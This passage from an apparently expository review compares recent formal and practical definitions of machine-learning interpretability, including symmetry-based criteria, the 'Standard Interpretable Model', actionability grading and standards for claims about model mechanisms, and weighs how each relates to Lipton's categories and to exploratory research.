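The same group acknowledged this weakness in January 2026. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, conclude that the ability to predict a model's outputs is essential to interpretability "but not enough". A symmetry, in the mathematical sense, is a change that leaves something important as it was, as a quarter turn does to a square. They require an interpretable model to have four:

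- Inference equivariance, as before.
- Information invariance. The model can discard details that don't matter to the task, such as the brightness of one pixel in a picture of a cat, without losing information that does.
- Concept-closure invariance. The model's concepts keep their meaning when someone translates them into the user's.
- Structural invariance. The model belongs to a family of functions that the user can reason about.

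The last of these rules out some cases of prediction without understanding, and it makes the verdict depend on the person. In their example, a model favours "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and one user is a student who thinks only in weighted sums, with "yes" for a positive total. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the constant is b, then b must be negative to give "no" when both inputs are 0. To give "yes" for either input alone, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is positive too. Because b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is larger still, so the student predicts "yes" when both inputs are 1, but the model's answer is "no".

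The other user, a researcher, can also think in functions that bend, such as

x₁ + x₂ − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. So the same model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

The example depends on knowing exactly how each person thinks, and the paper assumes that someone has supplied it. Real people are harder to describe. The student could memorise the four possible cases. In the apartment experiments, people could use a weighted sum of two features but not one of eight, so "thinks in weighted sums" would not have described them adequately.

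### The Standard Interpretable Model

In June 2026 a larger team that included several of the same researchers reorganised the theory. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to score how far each concept applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. They start from three premises about what such a user needs:

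- The model and the user must agree on what concepts mean. If enlarging an apple in a picture raises the user's score for "size", it must raise the model's score as well.
- The output must depend only on those concepts. Turning the apple upside down changes neither its size nor its roundness, so it must not change the prediction.
- The model must combine concepts in a way the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions would be well defined, but no person could use it.

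Each premise is expressed as a symmetry, and each symmetry as a quantity that a program can calculate. For instance, if the user can follow only linear functions, the program can compare a function's value at a point with the average of its values at equal distances on either side. For 2c at c = 3, the values at 2 and 4 are 4 and 8, and their average is 6, which equals 2 × 3. For c², the values at the same two points are 4 and 16, and their average is 10 instead of 9, so c² fails the test.

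These measures expose faults. To test agreement about meaning, the team made increasingly red copies of a picture of a digit and asked two models that handle both images and text which picture in each pair was redder. The answer sometimes changed when the team swapped the pictures' positions. To test dependence on concepts, they used a scale from 0, where the output depends entirely on the explanation, to 1, where it doesn't depend on it at all. The chains of thought of the language model Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8. Steerling-8B, the language model with named concepts, scored below 0.1 with only about 500 of them. But the team left Steerling's unnamed concepts out of the calculation, so the low score doesn't show that the named ones determine the complete model's output.

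The paper also reports that its own language models match opaque ones without any compromise on interpretability, but its results are less clear-cut. A small model that predicted text from 623 concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a part that can use any other information, closed most of the gap. But the residual can change the output while every concept stays the same, which violates the premise about dependence. Developers can switch off the residual to meet the premise, but the model then predicts about as badly as the concepts-only one.

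### Do these definitions recover Lipton's categories?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* treats simulatability and decomposability as consequences of its requirement that users can follow how the model combines concepts. Whether this holds depends on how the paper describes the user. A weighted sum of 3,000 concepts passes the test for linear functions just as a sum of three does, so the test doesn't guarantee simulatability without a limit on the number of concepts. Decomposability also needs the premise about meaning, because it requires meaningful inputs.

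| Proposal | What it assumes about the user | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundations of Interpretable Models* | Predicts by some function, with no limit on time | Only the ability to predict outputs | Partly, if the model works through shared concepts | No |
| *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* | Can reason about a known family of functions | If that family contains only models small enough to work through | For the step from concepts to output | No |
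| *The Standard Interpretable Model* | Has a fixed vocabulary and limited computing power | If the premises limit size as well as form | For the step from concepts to output | No |

None of the three covers the network that detects the concepts, which may be as opaque as any other network. They also don't cover whether training reaches a unique solution.

These proposals may not have refuted Murphy. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* admits that its definition is "not universal". The January paper answers that a definition can mention the user and still be universal, because the same conditions apply to everyone. This is true in the way that "within walking distance" has one definition for everyone, "no further than the person can walk", but applying that definition still requires finding out how far a particular person can walk. *The Standard Interpretable Model* comes closer to Murphy's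 position. It compares its premises to Euclid's postulates and says that different premises lead to different, internally consistent theories of interpretability. It offers a general recipe for writing definitions and leaves open whether its list of symmetries is complete.

The recipe is still useful because once people agree on the premises, they can check a model against them by calculation, without a user study. User studies can then focus on whether the premises describe the people concerned.

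### Judging by use

Orgad and colleagues focus less on defining interpretability than on making research on it useful. They are responding to complaints, including Krishnan's, that the research has had little practical effect. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. By an action, they mean a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

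They grade such work on how precisely it specifies the action (concreteness) and how much evidence there is that the action helps (validation).

| Concreteness | Validation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A 2021 account by Geva and colleagues of some network layers as a memory that stores keys and values |
| High | Low | Untested proposals for checking scientific models so that people can trust their predictions |
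| High | High | Later methods that use this account to edit what a model has stored |

They also object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Researchers who use a network's internal features to steer its behaviour should compare the results with those of ordinary prompting or further training. On AxBench, a benchmark that makes this comparison for language models, the ordinary methods often worked better. Such comparisons are the most valuable part of the proposal, because they can show that a method isn't worth using even if its explanations are correct.

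The word "actionable" is becoming ambiguous. Orgad and colleagues use it for research that leads to decisions, and they note an older use for explanations that tell people how to get a different outcome, such as approval for a loan. Barbiero and colleagues use it for definitions that tell developers how to build an interpretable model, and they complain that Orgad and colleagues' account doesn't do this.

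### Standards for claims about a model

Lee and colleagues set standards for individual claims about a model's workings. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on slightly different inputs. It should also predict what the model will do in new conditions.

A translation model illustrates why prediction matters. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men, which would not. Both explanations fit all the training examples, but they make different predictions about a male nurse, which researchers can test.

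By these standards, Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods as follows:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Their most detailed argument is against sparse autoencoders. In one study they cite, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on chat conversations and found a feature connected with a model's refusals, but the feature did not generalise to ordinary web text.

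### Does usefulness replace a definition?

Orgad and colleagues' definition applies only to work that is already "interpretability-oriented", meaning that it aims to explain or analyse a model. The definition therefore presupposes a rough idea of interpretability, without which almost any useful test would qualify. For example, a table of error rates for different groups of patients analyses a model and may lead a hospital to stop using it, but most people would call that evaluation. Lee and colleagues' standards don't separate interpretability from evaluation either. The claim "This model refuses more applicants from Northside" can be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive without describing how the model works. Lee and colleagues partly accept this, since their thesis is that rigorous interpretation is a kind of evaluation.

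Orgad and colleagues also use the older concepts when they explain how to measure success. They ask whether an explanation identifies the components that cause a behaviour, which is a version of faithfulness, and whether its audience can understand it. They need both criteria because an action can succeed for the wrong reason. A developer might suppress a feature labelled "flattery", see the model's answers improve, and never learn that the feature tracked answer length instead.

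A rough idea of interpretability is enough for reviewing research, much as doctors can compare treatments without an exact definition of health. Deciding whether a particular model is interpretable requires something more precise. If a contract requires a bank to buy an interpretable model, for example, the bank can't use research on similar models to establish that this one complies. It needs conditions it can check and a description of the people who have to understand the model. The mathematical definitions are better suited to this task, provided that the contract states their premises.

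### What happens to exploratory research?

Some researchers fear that a test of usefulness would discourage work whose value nobody can foresee. Orgad and colleagues cite Bau, who defended curiosity-driven research in 2025, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. Orgad and colleagues reply that exploratory work is "imperative", and that they want to track practical results without demanding them of every paper.

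Their own examples support Bau more than they acknowledge. The 2021 account of layers as memories scores low on both scales, yet it led to the editing methods that score high on both. Induction heads, a mechanism found in language models, later influenced the design of the Mamba architecture. A reviewer who applied the scales when either finding was new could not have known what it would lead to.

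Orgad and colleagues want actionability to be a "core evaluation criterion", and they begin their checklist by asking researchers to name a specific problem that their work aims eventually to solve. If conferences used the checklist to choose papers, researchers doing exploratory work with no application in mind would have a reason to invent one. It would be safer to judge the actionability of a whole line of research after several years.

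Lee and colleagues' standards fit early work better, because a claim can be testable long before anyone has a use for it. They would still exclude some early work, such as pictures of what a neuron responds to, which may give researchers ideas without amounting to a claim that a test could disprove.
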